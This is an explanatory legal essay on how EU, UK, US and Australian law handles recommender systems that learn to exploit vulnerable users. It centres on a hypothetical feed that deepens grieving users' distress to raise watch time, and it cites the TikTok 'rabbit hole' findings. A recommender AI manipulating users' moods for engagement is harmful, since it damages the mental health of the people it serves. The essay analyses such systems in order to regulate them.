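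The guidelines give the example of a music service that infers people's moods and chooses songs to match. Such a service is not likely to cause significant harm if it avoids playing too many depressing songs. The midnight feed does roughly the opposite, but the example shows that responding to someone's mood is not enough to break the ban.

If the person were a 15-year-old instead of the widow, the regulator would not have to prove a manipulative technique or an impaired decision, because age is a listed vulnerability. The Commission also recommends a precautionary approach when harm to such groups is uncertain. One of its examples is a game that uses AI to personalise unpredictable rewards and encourage compulsive play, affecting children's sleep, concentration and schoolwork.

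The case could still fail if the feed treated distressed adults the same way, because the operator would argue that the feed exploited distress rather than youth. A regulator could answer that teenagers find it harder to stop, and support this by showing that the same videos keep them watching longer than adults. The guidelines also distinguish "deliberate" addictive design from the legitimate pursuit of engagement, which could give the operator another argument about intent, although Article 5(1)(b) itself covers effects.

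### Is the threshold too high?

The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold as high and some of the elements as highly subjective. For example, it would be difficult to establish in practice that a technique influences how people form their values and opinions. The Act also doesn't define "significant harm", "appreciably impair" or "incidental", which raise similar problems. The Commission often uses "plausible" and "reasonably likely" interchangeably, but a causal link can be plausible without being likely.

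The defence of the bans' narrow scope is that outright bans with very large fines should be reserved for serious cases. A ban on every system that influenced people through their emotions would cover much of advertising, and Recital 29 protects common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law. Other laws can deal with lesser harms. Consumer law does not require significant harm, and the Digital Services Act imposes separate duties on large platforms.

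That is a good reason to require serious harm, but it does not explain why the ban covers only certain vulnerabilities. If a system drives two people to self-harm by exploiting their despair, the harm is equally serious whether the despair comes from poverty or bereavement. The manipulation ban may cover the bereaved person, but only with the additional proof it requires.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

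National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. No authority appears to have announced a fine under either ban by early December 2026. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) reported in September that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Euronews described incidents at AI laboratories as the first enforcement test of the AI rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

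The Commission's AI Office may get more time to fine platform and model operators in its own cases. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that, under a draft procedure, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years. This could help with patterns that take years to discover.

The "digital omnibus", a 2026 package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, added two further bans to Article 5. They took effect on 2 December and prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For sexual images, a regulator has to prove what the system generates and that the person did not consent, but not that the system distorted behaviour or caused significant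 harm. Lawmakers can write such a simple rule when the output itself is wrongful. A similar rule would be hard to write for the midnight feed, where each video may be harmless to most viewers.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

A new consumer law could fill some of the gaps. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the directive's general rules and adds new ones on manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have not yet taken positions on it.

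Two changes in the proposal would help in a case about the midnight feed. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, and it recognises that personal circumstances, as well as categories such as age, can make people vulnerable. Under the first change, watching another video at 2 a.m. would clearly count as a decision that a company can distort.

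The new definition of vulnerability includes any "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. This could include bereavement, and perhaps severe loneliness. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) points out that the wording comes from the existing directive's rules on aggressive practices. Those rules apply only if the trader is aware of the misfortune. If courts carried this condition over, a company whose optimizer had found grieving users without its staff knowing could say it was unaware of them.

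According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposal and the proposed KIDS Act on children's safety online would also be the first EU legislation to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also classify books and television as addictive. The objection to the word "addiction" has some force, but a regulator could measure lost sleep or failed attempts to stop without diagnosing anyone. The comparison with books is weaker, because a novel cannot adapt to a sleepless reader the way a social media feed can.

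*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one proposed remedy is an off switch for addictive features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that the proposal leaves too much to users. This criticism seems fair for compulsive use, since a person who cannot stop watching may not turn off the feature that keeps her watching. The same article reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year. That figure includes the value of lost time, which American courts have not clearly accepted as an injury in itself.

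The proposal's clearest omission is a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The Commission's 2025 public consultation listed advertisements that exploit "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states" as a problem, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal does not. It prohibits advertising based on profiling only when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the advertising uses specially protected categories of data, such as health data.

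The rule on personalised prices does cover vulnerable adults, but again only if the trader knows of their vulnerability with reasonable certainty. Traders would not have to process extra personal data to find out. This protects privacy, but it also means a company could let its pricing system learn who is desperate and avoid liability by never checking what the system had learned.

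## What must European regulators show about profiling and platform risk?

Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, regulators have less to prove than under the AI Act. Some of its rules ban platforms from using certain personal data for certain purposes, and a regulator only has to show that a platform did so. Other rules require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and a regulator has to show that a platform did this badly. Neither kind of rule requires proof that anyone meant to exploit users or that a particular user was harmed, so a company can break these rules without exploiting anyone.

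### Bans on using certain data

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) restricts profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict someone's traits or behaviour, in three places:

- Article 26(3) bans adverts based on profiling that uses specially protected data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.
- Article 28(2) bans adverts based on profiling with any of a user's personal data, if the platform is aware with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor.
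- Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling.

Suppose a platform advertises sleeping pills to users whose medical data indicate insomnia. Under Article 26(3), a regulator has to show that the platform displayed the adverts and that the profiling behind them used health data. This is close to proving dependence, but the regulator doesn't have to show that the adverts exploited a weakness. It also doesn't have to prove gain or harm, so it doesn't matter whether anyone bought the pills, whether the platform earned more than it would have from other adverts, or whether the pills hurt anyone.

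Lawmakers decided in advance that this use of data is too risky, so nobody has to argue about harm case by case. But the ban also stops some useful advertising. A charity can't use health profiling to tell people with diabetes about free eye tests, even if they have agreed, because Article 26(3) has no exception for consent. The ban covers only adverts, so it would not apply to the midnight feed's choice of ordinary videos.

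The rule for children is harder to evade with a proxy, since it covers every kind of personal data about the child. But it applies only when the platform is aware that the user is a minor, and Article 28(3) does not oblige the platform to process extra data to find out. A 13-year-old who gives her age as 19 may keep receiving profiled adverts. The rule also allows contextual advertising, in which the advertiser chooses the surrounding content instead of the audience. Suppose a company advertises slimming products next to dieting videos, and the recommender has learned which teenagers linger on those videos. The adverts will then reach those teenagers through profiling that the ban arguably doesn't cover.

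Article 38 is easier to enforce because a regulator can check whether the platform offers a feed without profiling. This option does little for people who never switch it on, but it provides a realistic baseline for measuring harm because it runs on the same platform with much the same videos. However, the people who choose that feed probably differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would not be enough to show that profiling harms anyone.

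### When ordinary data reveal something sensitive

In the two-feed example, the optimizer used a proxy for a sensitive data field after the field was deleted. The Court of Justice of the European Union has partly closed this gap in rulings on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 26(3) uses the GDPR's list of protected data, so the rulings should apply to it too.

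Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of this information online. The declarations included the name of a spouse or partner, which can reveal a person's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data from which someone could deduce a protected trait counts as processing protected data.

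Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, concerned Meta's collection of data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps. The Court held that this can amount to processing protected data if the visits reveal a protected trait, whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. This helps regulators in cases about optimizers, because a company can't defend itself by saying that it never meant to find out who was ill.

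The inference does not have to be certain either. In a 2024 case about a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon, the Court treated customers' orders as health data, even though some customers may have been buying for someone else.

It is less clear how weak an inference can be and still count. Suppose 10% of a platform's users are depressed, but 14% of those who watch after midnight are. An optimizer can make money from that difference over millions of users, but watching after midnight reveals very little about any one person. If it counted as health data, almost everything people do online would too, because most behaviour is slightly correlated with some illness. But if the Court required near-certainty, a combination of weak signals could escape the rule, as it could under the AI Act guidelines. The system may also never label anyone as depressed, because it can learn directly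 that certain users click on certain adverts at certain hours.

The list covers depression and gambling disorder as matters of health, but it omits many other vulnerabilities, such as debt, loneliness and bereavement. A lender could therefore profile people by signs of financial desperation without breaking Article 26(3), unless those signs also revealed a protected trait.

### Can a problem gambler consent to targeted marketing?

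Outside the advertising bans, European privacy law often allows a company to profile people who have consented. A vulnerable person whose consent was invalid could show that the profiling was unlawful without proving that the system had responded to his weakness. A recovering gambling addict tried this in England, where the relevant law came from the EU.

The claimant, known as RTM, used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019. The company placed cookies on his devices, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. He argued that this was unlawful and had caused him to gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have. In January 2025 the High Court ruled in his favour, according to Brick Court Chambers' *High Court rules against Sky Betting & Gaming in data protection claim* (2025). Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had taken deliberate actions that indicated consent,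 but found that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. She concluded that everything the company did with his data in that period was unlawful.

The Court of Appeal overturned this decision on 21 April 2026. According to the official summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test of consent is objective. A company must prove that the person clearly indicated agreement, and that this indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what the person was thinking, and whether the person was vulnerable is not relevant to consent. Both the company and the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, had accepted that it could matter whether the company knew, or should have known, that a customer was a problem gambler, but the court disagreed. It sent the case back to the High Court.

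A good practical argument for this result is that a website can record that someone ticked a box but can't observe whether compulsion made him do it. Under the High Court's test, a company might break the law with no reliable way of finding out, or might question its customers about their mental health to be safe. The argument is weaker when a company's own records show someone betting at four in the morning and chasing losses, but the Court of Appeal's rule makes no exception for such a company.

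Even when consent is valid, the GDPR requires companies to process data fairly. IMGL's *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* says the judgment contains warnings about fairness towards vulnerable people, and Lewis Silkin (2026) suggests that the judges' side remarks may have opened up a different line of argument. A fairness claim would depend on what the company did with the gambler's data, which is closer to the working definition of exploitation than consent is. But the gambler would probably need evidence that the marketing responded to his compulsion, which he would not have needed if his consent had been invalid.

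### Deceptive interfaces

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. According to the recitals, an interface can do this "either on purpose or in effect". A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that a designer meant to trick anyone, or that the design caused an injury.

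Article 25 looks well suited to the midnight feed, but it has a large exception for practices covered by the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. If an interface pushes someone to buy a subscription, the directive probably covers it, and if it tricks her into sharing her data, the GDPR does. Article 25's remaining scope depends on how broadly courts interpret "covered". The proposed Digital Fairness Act could narrow that scope further by bringing the decision to keep watching more clearly under consumer law.

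The article still has some force. The Commission used it in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, when it fined X €120 million in December 2025. One breach was selling blue ticks that users could mistake for proof that X had verified an account. Unlike a blue tick, which anyone can see, a pattern in a personalised feed may be visible only to the person who receives it.

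### A duty to look for risks and reduce them

Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large platforms and search engines. Article 34 requires them to identify and assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being and harm to the rights of children. Platforms must consider how the design of their recommenders influences each risk. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks they find.

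A breach therefore consists of a poor assessment or weak safeguards, and the Commission does not have to name an injured user or prove intent. One recital gives, as an example of a risk to children, interfaces that "intentionally or unintentionally exploit the weaknesses and inexperience of minors". That is very close to the case of the midnight feed, although the duty is to assess the risk, not to guarantee that no child comes to harm.

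These articles also remove much of the advantage that a company can gain in American cases by not studying its own feed. Under Article 34, a company breaks the law if it never examines what its feed does at night. A company could still carry out a superficial assessment, so the Commission's main task is to judge the quality of the assessments.

A company's state of mind matters when the Commission wants to impose a fine. Article 74, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover if the company broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". The negligence must be in breaching the duty, for example by leaving obvious data out of an assessment, so the Commission doesn't have to show that the company foresaw harm to any particular user.

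### The preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission applied these duties to feeds in three sets of preliminary findings. Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case so that the company can inspect the evidence and reply in writing before any decision.

| Findings | What the assessment neglected | Safeguards judged ineffective | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
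| TikTok, addictive design (6 February) | Minors' use at night, how often people open the app | Screen-time tools, parental controls | Infinite scroll disabled over time, effective breaks including at night, an adapted recommender |
| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design (10 July) | Minors' use at night, effects of autoplay, infinite scroll and personalised recommendations, how optimising reels and stories could lead to excessive use | Time limits and other time tools, parental controls, mental health tips | Autoplay and infinite scroll off by default, effective breaks, a less engagement-oriented recommender |
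| TikTok, "rabbit holes" (6 November) | How the recommender leads people into long runs of similar videos | Measures to diversify the feed, the "not interested" button, refreshing the feed | More reliance on stated preferences, no use of viewing time, easier controls, regular testing |

In its February findings, the European Commission described infinite scroll and autoplay as features that put TikTok users into "autopilot mode". It objected that TikTok's screen-time reminders are easy to dismiss and that its parental controls require time and skill from parents. The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless"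 and said it would challenge them by every available means.

The case against Meta is similar. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded available information about how long minors use its platforms at night. In New Mexico, such information was evidence of what Meta knew, but here leaving it out of the assessment is part of the breach. The Commission also found that teenagers can easily dismiss time-management tools, even those Meta switches on by default, and that these tools do not meaningfully reduce use.

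These two cases, like much of the American evidence on autoplay and notifications, don't show that a feed behaves differently because a user is vulnerable. The Commission doesn't have to show this, because a feature that works the same way for everyone can still create a risk that the platform should have assessed.

Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable and argues that the findings are easier to understand as strategy and symbolism. Articles 34 and 35 of the Act do not mention infinite scroll, and a general duty to reduce risk does not obviously give the Commission the power to choose a platform's features. The Commission can reply that Article 35 lists design changes and the testing and adapting of recommenders among the possible safeguards. It would still have to explain why milder measures would not be enough.

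### TikTok's rabbit holes

The November case resembles the midnight feed much more closely. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* states that the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends. This can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

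*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, the Commission obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. The officials deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which look harmless one at a time. This makes it harder for TikTok to blame the content, because the alleged harm comes from the recommender showing such videos repeatedly. The officials also said that they had enough information without seeing the exact algorithm. They are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also means that outsiders can't yet judge how good the tests were.

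The most telling finding is that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something with the "not interested" button, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). Suppose a woman recovering from an eating disorder presses the button on a dieting video, then watches the next one to the end because she can't look away. The feed gives more weight to her viewing time than to the button. This is good evidence that the system can put a compulsion ahead of a stated wish, and it helps distinguish this case from that of the baking enthusiast, whose viewing and stated wishes usually match.

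It does not establish all three links. The feed presumably responds to baking videos by the same rule, so showing dependence requires evidence that lingering on sad or dieting videos is a proxy for distress. Gain is plausible, since the system uses viewing time to choose what comes next, but the Commission has not published any measurement of how much longer people stay as a result. On harm, the Commission says that repeated exposure "can" damage mental health. That may be enough to show a risk under Article 34, but it does not show that particular users were worse off than they would have been with a more varied feed.

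TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. It also said it gives users direct control over what they see. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that TikTok could be fined in 2027 if it doesn't resolve the problem. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have made a final decision in any of the three cases, and it was still investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram separately. A case can end without a fine; in December 2025, for example, the Commission closed an inquiry into TikTok's advertising transparency by accepting binding commitments.

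### How good does an assessment have to be?

In its 2025 risk assessment, TikTok acknowledges that repetition, which it calls "Concentrated Content", may harm people's well-being even if every video complies with its rules. But Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, shows that TikTok rated this risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges, extended use and people comparing themselves with others. TikTok rated the category's risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. These ratings don't show how likely a rabbit hole is, or how much the recommender contributes to it.

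Some of the evidence for the lower rating also doesn't show whether TikTok's safeguards work. The main safeguard, "dispersion", is meant to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos on themes that may be harmful if repeated. But TikTok based its rating partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its policies on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that TikTok allows, so counting removals doesn't measure whether the feed still recommends one video after another on the same theme. Isola adds that TikTok measures its user tools by how many people adopt them, not by their effect.

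Better evidence may exist. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, TikTok had made changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His death alone can't show what difference the changes would have made. But if TikTok assigned users to the group at random, comparing them with everyone else would show whether the changes reduced repetition, and perhaps whether they reduced harm. If the company had results from such a comparison, a regulator could reasonably ask why an assessment relied on removals.

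Even with good figures, somebody has to decide how much improvement is enough. Suppose dispersion cuts the number of self-harm videos a teenager sees in an evening from 30 to 20. It has worked in one sense, but few psychiatrists would call the result safe. Isola reads "effective" in terms of outcomes: how often and for how long people receive recommendations that are harmful because they are repetitive. TikTok does not say in its report how much repetition it tolerates, but Article 35 doesn't set a limit either. The company can therefore argue that it recognised the risk, took several measures and had no way of knowing that they fell short.

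Dittmer (2026) makes a related criticism in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, which also cites Amnesty International's tests of the For You feed. Because enforcement starts from the platforms' own reports, regulators have to prove non-compliance without clear standards to measure it against. Dittmer wants binding design standards that companies must show they meet. Fixed standards would be easier to enforce, but they could miss new patterns an optimizer finds, which a general duty to assess risk can cover.

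The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Like the advertising bans, it would not require regulators to prove harm. But the word "solely" could make it easy to satisfy, since a platform might add a short questionnaire about hobbies and still base almost all its recommendations on viewing time.

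## When a law asks for a state of mind, whose mind counts?

Several of the rules described so far depend on what somebody knew or meant, including American civil penalties, punitive damages in California and the proposed EU rule on personalised prices. A company has no mind, and the engineers who built the midnight feed may know nothing about what it has learned. A court might look for the required state of mind in the company's staff, in the way the company runs its business, or in the software. It might also decide that asking whose mind counts is a mistake.

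### Finding a person who knew

Courts usually give a company the state of mind of someone who acts for it. Under the older English approach, this person must be senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will", as a board member would. Some Australian statutes count any employee or agent acting for the company, but one person must still have all the required knowledge. As the Australian legal scholar Elise Bant explains in *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, knowledge in a large organisation is often scattered across teams and departments, so there may be no such person.

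Suppose a data analyst at the platform knows that the feed shows some late-night users more and more videos about loss. A psychologist on another team knows that people who watch such videos at night are often depressed. A court could combine the two facts and treat the company as knowing both. Critics call this aggregation unprincipled, and here it would credit the company with a conclusion that nobody there had drawn. Aggregation also achieves little when the work is mostly automated and hardly any employee knows even one of the relevant facts.

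Attribution becomes much easier once someone reports the problem. Say the platform launches the feed in January, the analyst sends a senior manager a report on the midnight pattern in June, and the feed runs unchanged until December. In January the effect is neither intended nor known. From June the company knows about the effect, and leaving the feed unchanged is a decision. The company may still want only watch time, so this isn't intent in the narrow sense. But it satisfies a law that requires knowledge, and it may count as intent in American tort law if the harm is substantially certain to continue. The findings of knowledge against Meta rested largely on internal research of this kind.

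Without such a report, a company can blame the machine. Bant argues that if the law insists on finding a human to blame, automation provides "a perfect deflective foil". An Australian royal commission on banking, which reported in 2019, heard that financial firms had charged customers for services they never provided, usually through automated deductions and over very long periods. One officer after another testified that they had not known about the problem, and the firms spoke of "systems errors". The commissioner, Hayne, thought that this mischaracterised dishonest conduct as ineptitude.

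### Reading a company's intentions from its systems

In *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025), Bant proposes an alternative called Systems Intentionality. A company acts through its procedures, pay schemes, software and everyday practices, and on her theory these systems reveal what it intends and knows. In her usual example, a cook who follows a cake recipe intends to make a cake, even if a food processor beats the eggs, and we can tell this without reading the cook's mind. A cook who claims to be following a cake recipe may produce a first batch of pancakes by mistake, but one who keeps serving pancakes to customers means to make them.

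The theory treats omissions as part of the company's system, so a check that the company removes or never adds is evidence of what it intends. The company is presumed to know the features its system needs to work, and it must prove any mistake it pleads. Promptly correcting bad results supports a claim of mistake, while a long delay undermines it.

Australian judges had already reasoned similarly about colleges that enrolled unsuitable students in government-funded courses. The statute prohibits "unconscionable" business conduct, roughly, conduct that violates society's standards of acceptable commercial behaviour. One college, Empower, used outside recruiters who earned a commission for each enrolment and had practically no training. The recruiters offered people in disadvantaged communities "free" laptops for signing up. There was no evidence that Empower had given them a script, and the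 regulator did not allege that any particular officer knew of specific misconduct. Justice Gleeson nevertheless held that the enrolment system was unconscionable and reflected "callous indifference" to consumer protection.

A second college paid its recruiters only for students who stayed enrolled until the date it could collect its government fee, and it dropped recruiters who brought in too few. Many complaints about recruiters reached its chief executive, but they led to no significant changes.

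These colleges' recruiters in effect worked as an optimizer. The colleges rewarded them for raising a number, at least one college got rid of those who failed to raise it, and the recruiters themselves found vulnerable students. The comparison is imperfect because Empower's published target group included disadvantaged communities, while the operator of the midnight feed never chose grieving people as its audience.

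The theory reached Australia's highest court in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). Captain Cook College had removed safeguards that protected people from enrolling unwittingly or in courses that didn't suit them. Bant reports that around half the students had withdrawn before the college could claim its fees when the safeguards were in place. The college's earnings rose sharply after it removed them. The court found the conduct unconscionable even without evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer, as the law firm Ashurst notes in *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*.

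Justice Gordon wrote that "[c]orporations 'think' and act through systems", and held that the new enrolment system was geared towards profit at the students' expense. Justice Edelman found that the college intended the bad enrolments because it chose them as a means to profit, even if it might not have desired them for their own sake. Both judges also held a senior executive, Mr Wills, personally liable for his part in the conduct.

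It is less certain how much of the theory the court as a whole adopted. Cheong writes in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported Gordon's relevant reasoning. Bant calls this "arguable" and the endorsement partial, because the court dealt only with the issues in that case. The decision doesn't bind courts outside Australia, although Cheong argues that English courts have been moving in the same direction without saying so.

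Captain Cook College knew why it had its safeguards and could predict what would happen when it removed them. A platform would be in much the same position if it dropped a limit on repetitive videos after learning that the limit reduced watch time. The theory is harder to apply to a pattern that emerges in training and that nobody examines. The mass of learned numbers that drives a feed is harder to read than written instructions, and the results are harder to observe because each user sees only her own videos.

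Bant answers that an algorithm's default settings and parameters reveal the company's choices, and they do reveal some. A company that chooses watch time as the objective intends people to watch for longer, but this doesn't establish that it intends to use their grief to make them do so. A response to grief isn't obviously a feature the feed needs, since the feed could run well without one. The two judges' versions of the theory may also lead to different results. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people, while Gordon accepted that a system can develop "organically as a practice". Gordon's version suits learned behaviour better, but she was describing practices that employees carry out and can therefore notice. For a feed, the argument becomes convincing once the company carries on after complaints, outside research or its own figures have made the pattern visible.

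### The programmer's mind

A court can also ask what the programmer knew. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal did this for software that made contracts with almost no human involvement.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software designed by one of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen. He had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether (another cryptocurrency) for when the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but neglected to update the program that kept its market supplied with orders. Orders ran short, the exchange automatically closed some customers' positions, and B2C2's software sold them ether at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades, and B2C2 sued.

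Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 had knowingly exploited it. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when the software made them, so Chief Justice Menon, writing for the majority, examined Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the software. Menon considered whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The court concluded that Boonen was not trying to take advantage of such a mistake. He had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he hadn't thought in any detail about how a trade at that price might come about.

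Menon applied this approach to "deterministic" algorithms, which always produce the same output from the same input and can't develop their own responses. One can trace such a program's output back to a choice the programmer made. The midnight feed may well be deterministic in the first sense, because a trained model with frozen settings can give the same videos for the same viewing history every time. But no programmer chose those responses. If a court asked what the engineers had in mind when they wrote the code, the truthful answer would be "watch time", even if the feed went on to exploit people regularly.

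Other parts of the ruling would still help. Menon wrote that programmers "are not expected to be prophets", so a court can ask whether they knew of that type of mistake, without asking whether they foresaw the precise one. By analogy, it might be enough that a feed's engineers knew such systems tend to find compulsive viewers. Later knowledge also counts if the person running the algorithm learns of the mistake and lets it continue in order to profit. So does wilful blindness, which the court treats as actual knowledge. For a feed that keeps adjusting after launch, what its operators knew in the following months is far more revealing than what its programmers knew when they wrote the code.

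### Dropping the question

Ayres and Balkin would avoid this search. They regard AI programs as risky agents without intentions, which people and companies use to act on their behalf. They start from the principle that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software. A firm that manages clients' money owes them the highest standard of care, even if a program does the managing. A platform that employed people to pick each user's videos would be responsible for their wrongdoing at work, and replacing them with a recommender should not reduce that responsibility.

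They propose two techniques. The first, for laws that require intention, is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second, for laws that would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, is to ask instead whether the people who designed, trained and ran the program took reasonable care. In their main example, a chatbot that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, reasonable care includes choosing training material carefully, testing thoroughly, filtering harmful output and updating the system as new problems appear. Warning users does not excuse a careless design. A court that applied this to the midnight feed would ask what a careful company would have tested before launch and monitored afterwards.

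The natural worry is that a company could be liable for behaviour that nobody could have foreseen. For example, a feed might begin showing betting clips to people who watch kitchen-tap repairs at lunchtime, because its data show that they are unusually likely to be recovering gamblers. Liability for the first week of this seems harsh. It may also deter nothing, because more care would not have prevented the behaviour, and the company might respond by abandoning personalisation that most people like.

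But reasonable care is itself a standard of fault, and the proposed presumption covers only foreseeable consequences. The company would probably escape liability for the first week. Its defense would be weaker after three months if a routine check on who was receiving betting clips would have exposed the pattern. As with the midnight feed, the general danger could still be foreseeable even if the trigger was surprising.

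The worry has more force against strict liability, which Ayres and Balkin would impose where the law already imposes it on human beings. They argue more broadly that companies should bear the costs of the risks they create. Here the platform earned money from the pattern and could look for it, while the gambler could do neither. That is a good reason to make the platform compensate him, but a much weaker reason to punish it.

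In the banking scandal, Australia's financial regulator tended to prefer claims that required no proof of fault, and it accepted stories of mistake and negligence when it settled cases. Bant argues that the law loses some of its power to condemn and deter when regulators ignore a company's state of mind. If the only issue is reasonable care, a platform that discovered the midnight pattern and kept it for the revenue looks no worse than one that carelessly missed it. A sensible compromise is to use an objective standard to decide whether the company is liable, and to consider its state of mind when deciding how severely to punish it. American unfairness law already works roughly this way.

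### Incentives and intentions in the software

Other scholars would still ask about intent, but in the software. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) suggests a legal fiction for tracing culpability in AI systems. Such approaches need a way to establish what a system is aiming at. Computer scientists have developed mathematical definitions of incentive and intention that don't refer to consciousness.

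The definition of incentive relies on a diagram of causes and effects. For the midnight feed, four items are enough: signs of grief, the videos chosen, the user's mood afterwards, and watch time, which is the objective. The arrows are:

- signs of grief → videos chosen
- videos chosen → mood
- mood → watch time
- videos chosen → watch time

Tom Everitt and colleagues say a system has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if it can do better on its objective by influencing that thing. Here the second and third arrows form a path from the videos through mood to watch time. If either were missing, the feed could not increase watch time by changing how anyone feels.

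Suppose a grieving user would watch ordinary videos for 30 minutes. Distressing videos are less enjoyable and would hold her attention for only 20 minutes if they didn't affect her mood. But they lower it, which keeps her scrolling for another 70 minutes. The distressing videos therefore result in 90 minutes of viewing, 70 of which depend on making her feel worse.

We can't tell this from the arrows alone. If low mood made people close the app, the same path would give the feed an incentive to cheer them up. An incentive also doesn't prove that the system has learned to act on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that can keep a user watching either with the comedy or drama he prefers or with addictive content. Both strategies earn the maximum score, so we can't tell from the score which one the system has adopted.

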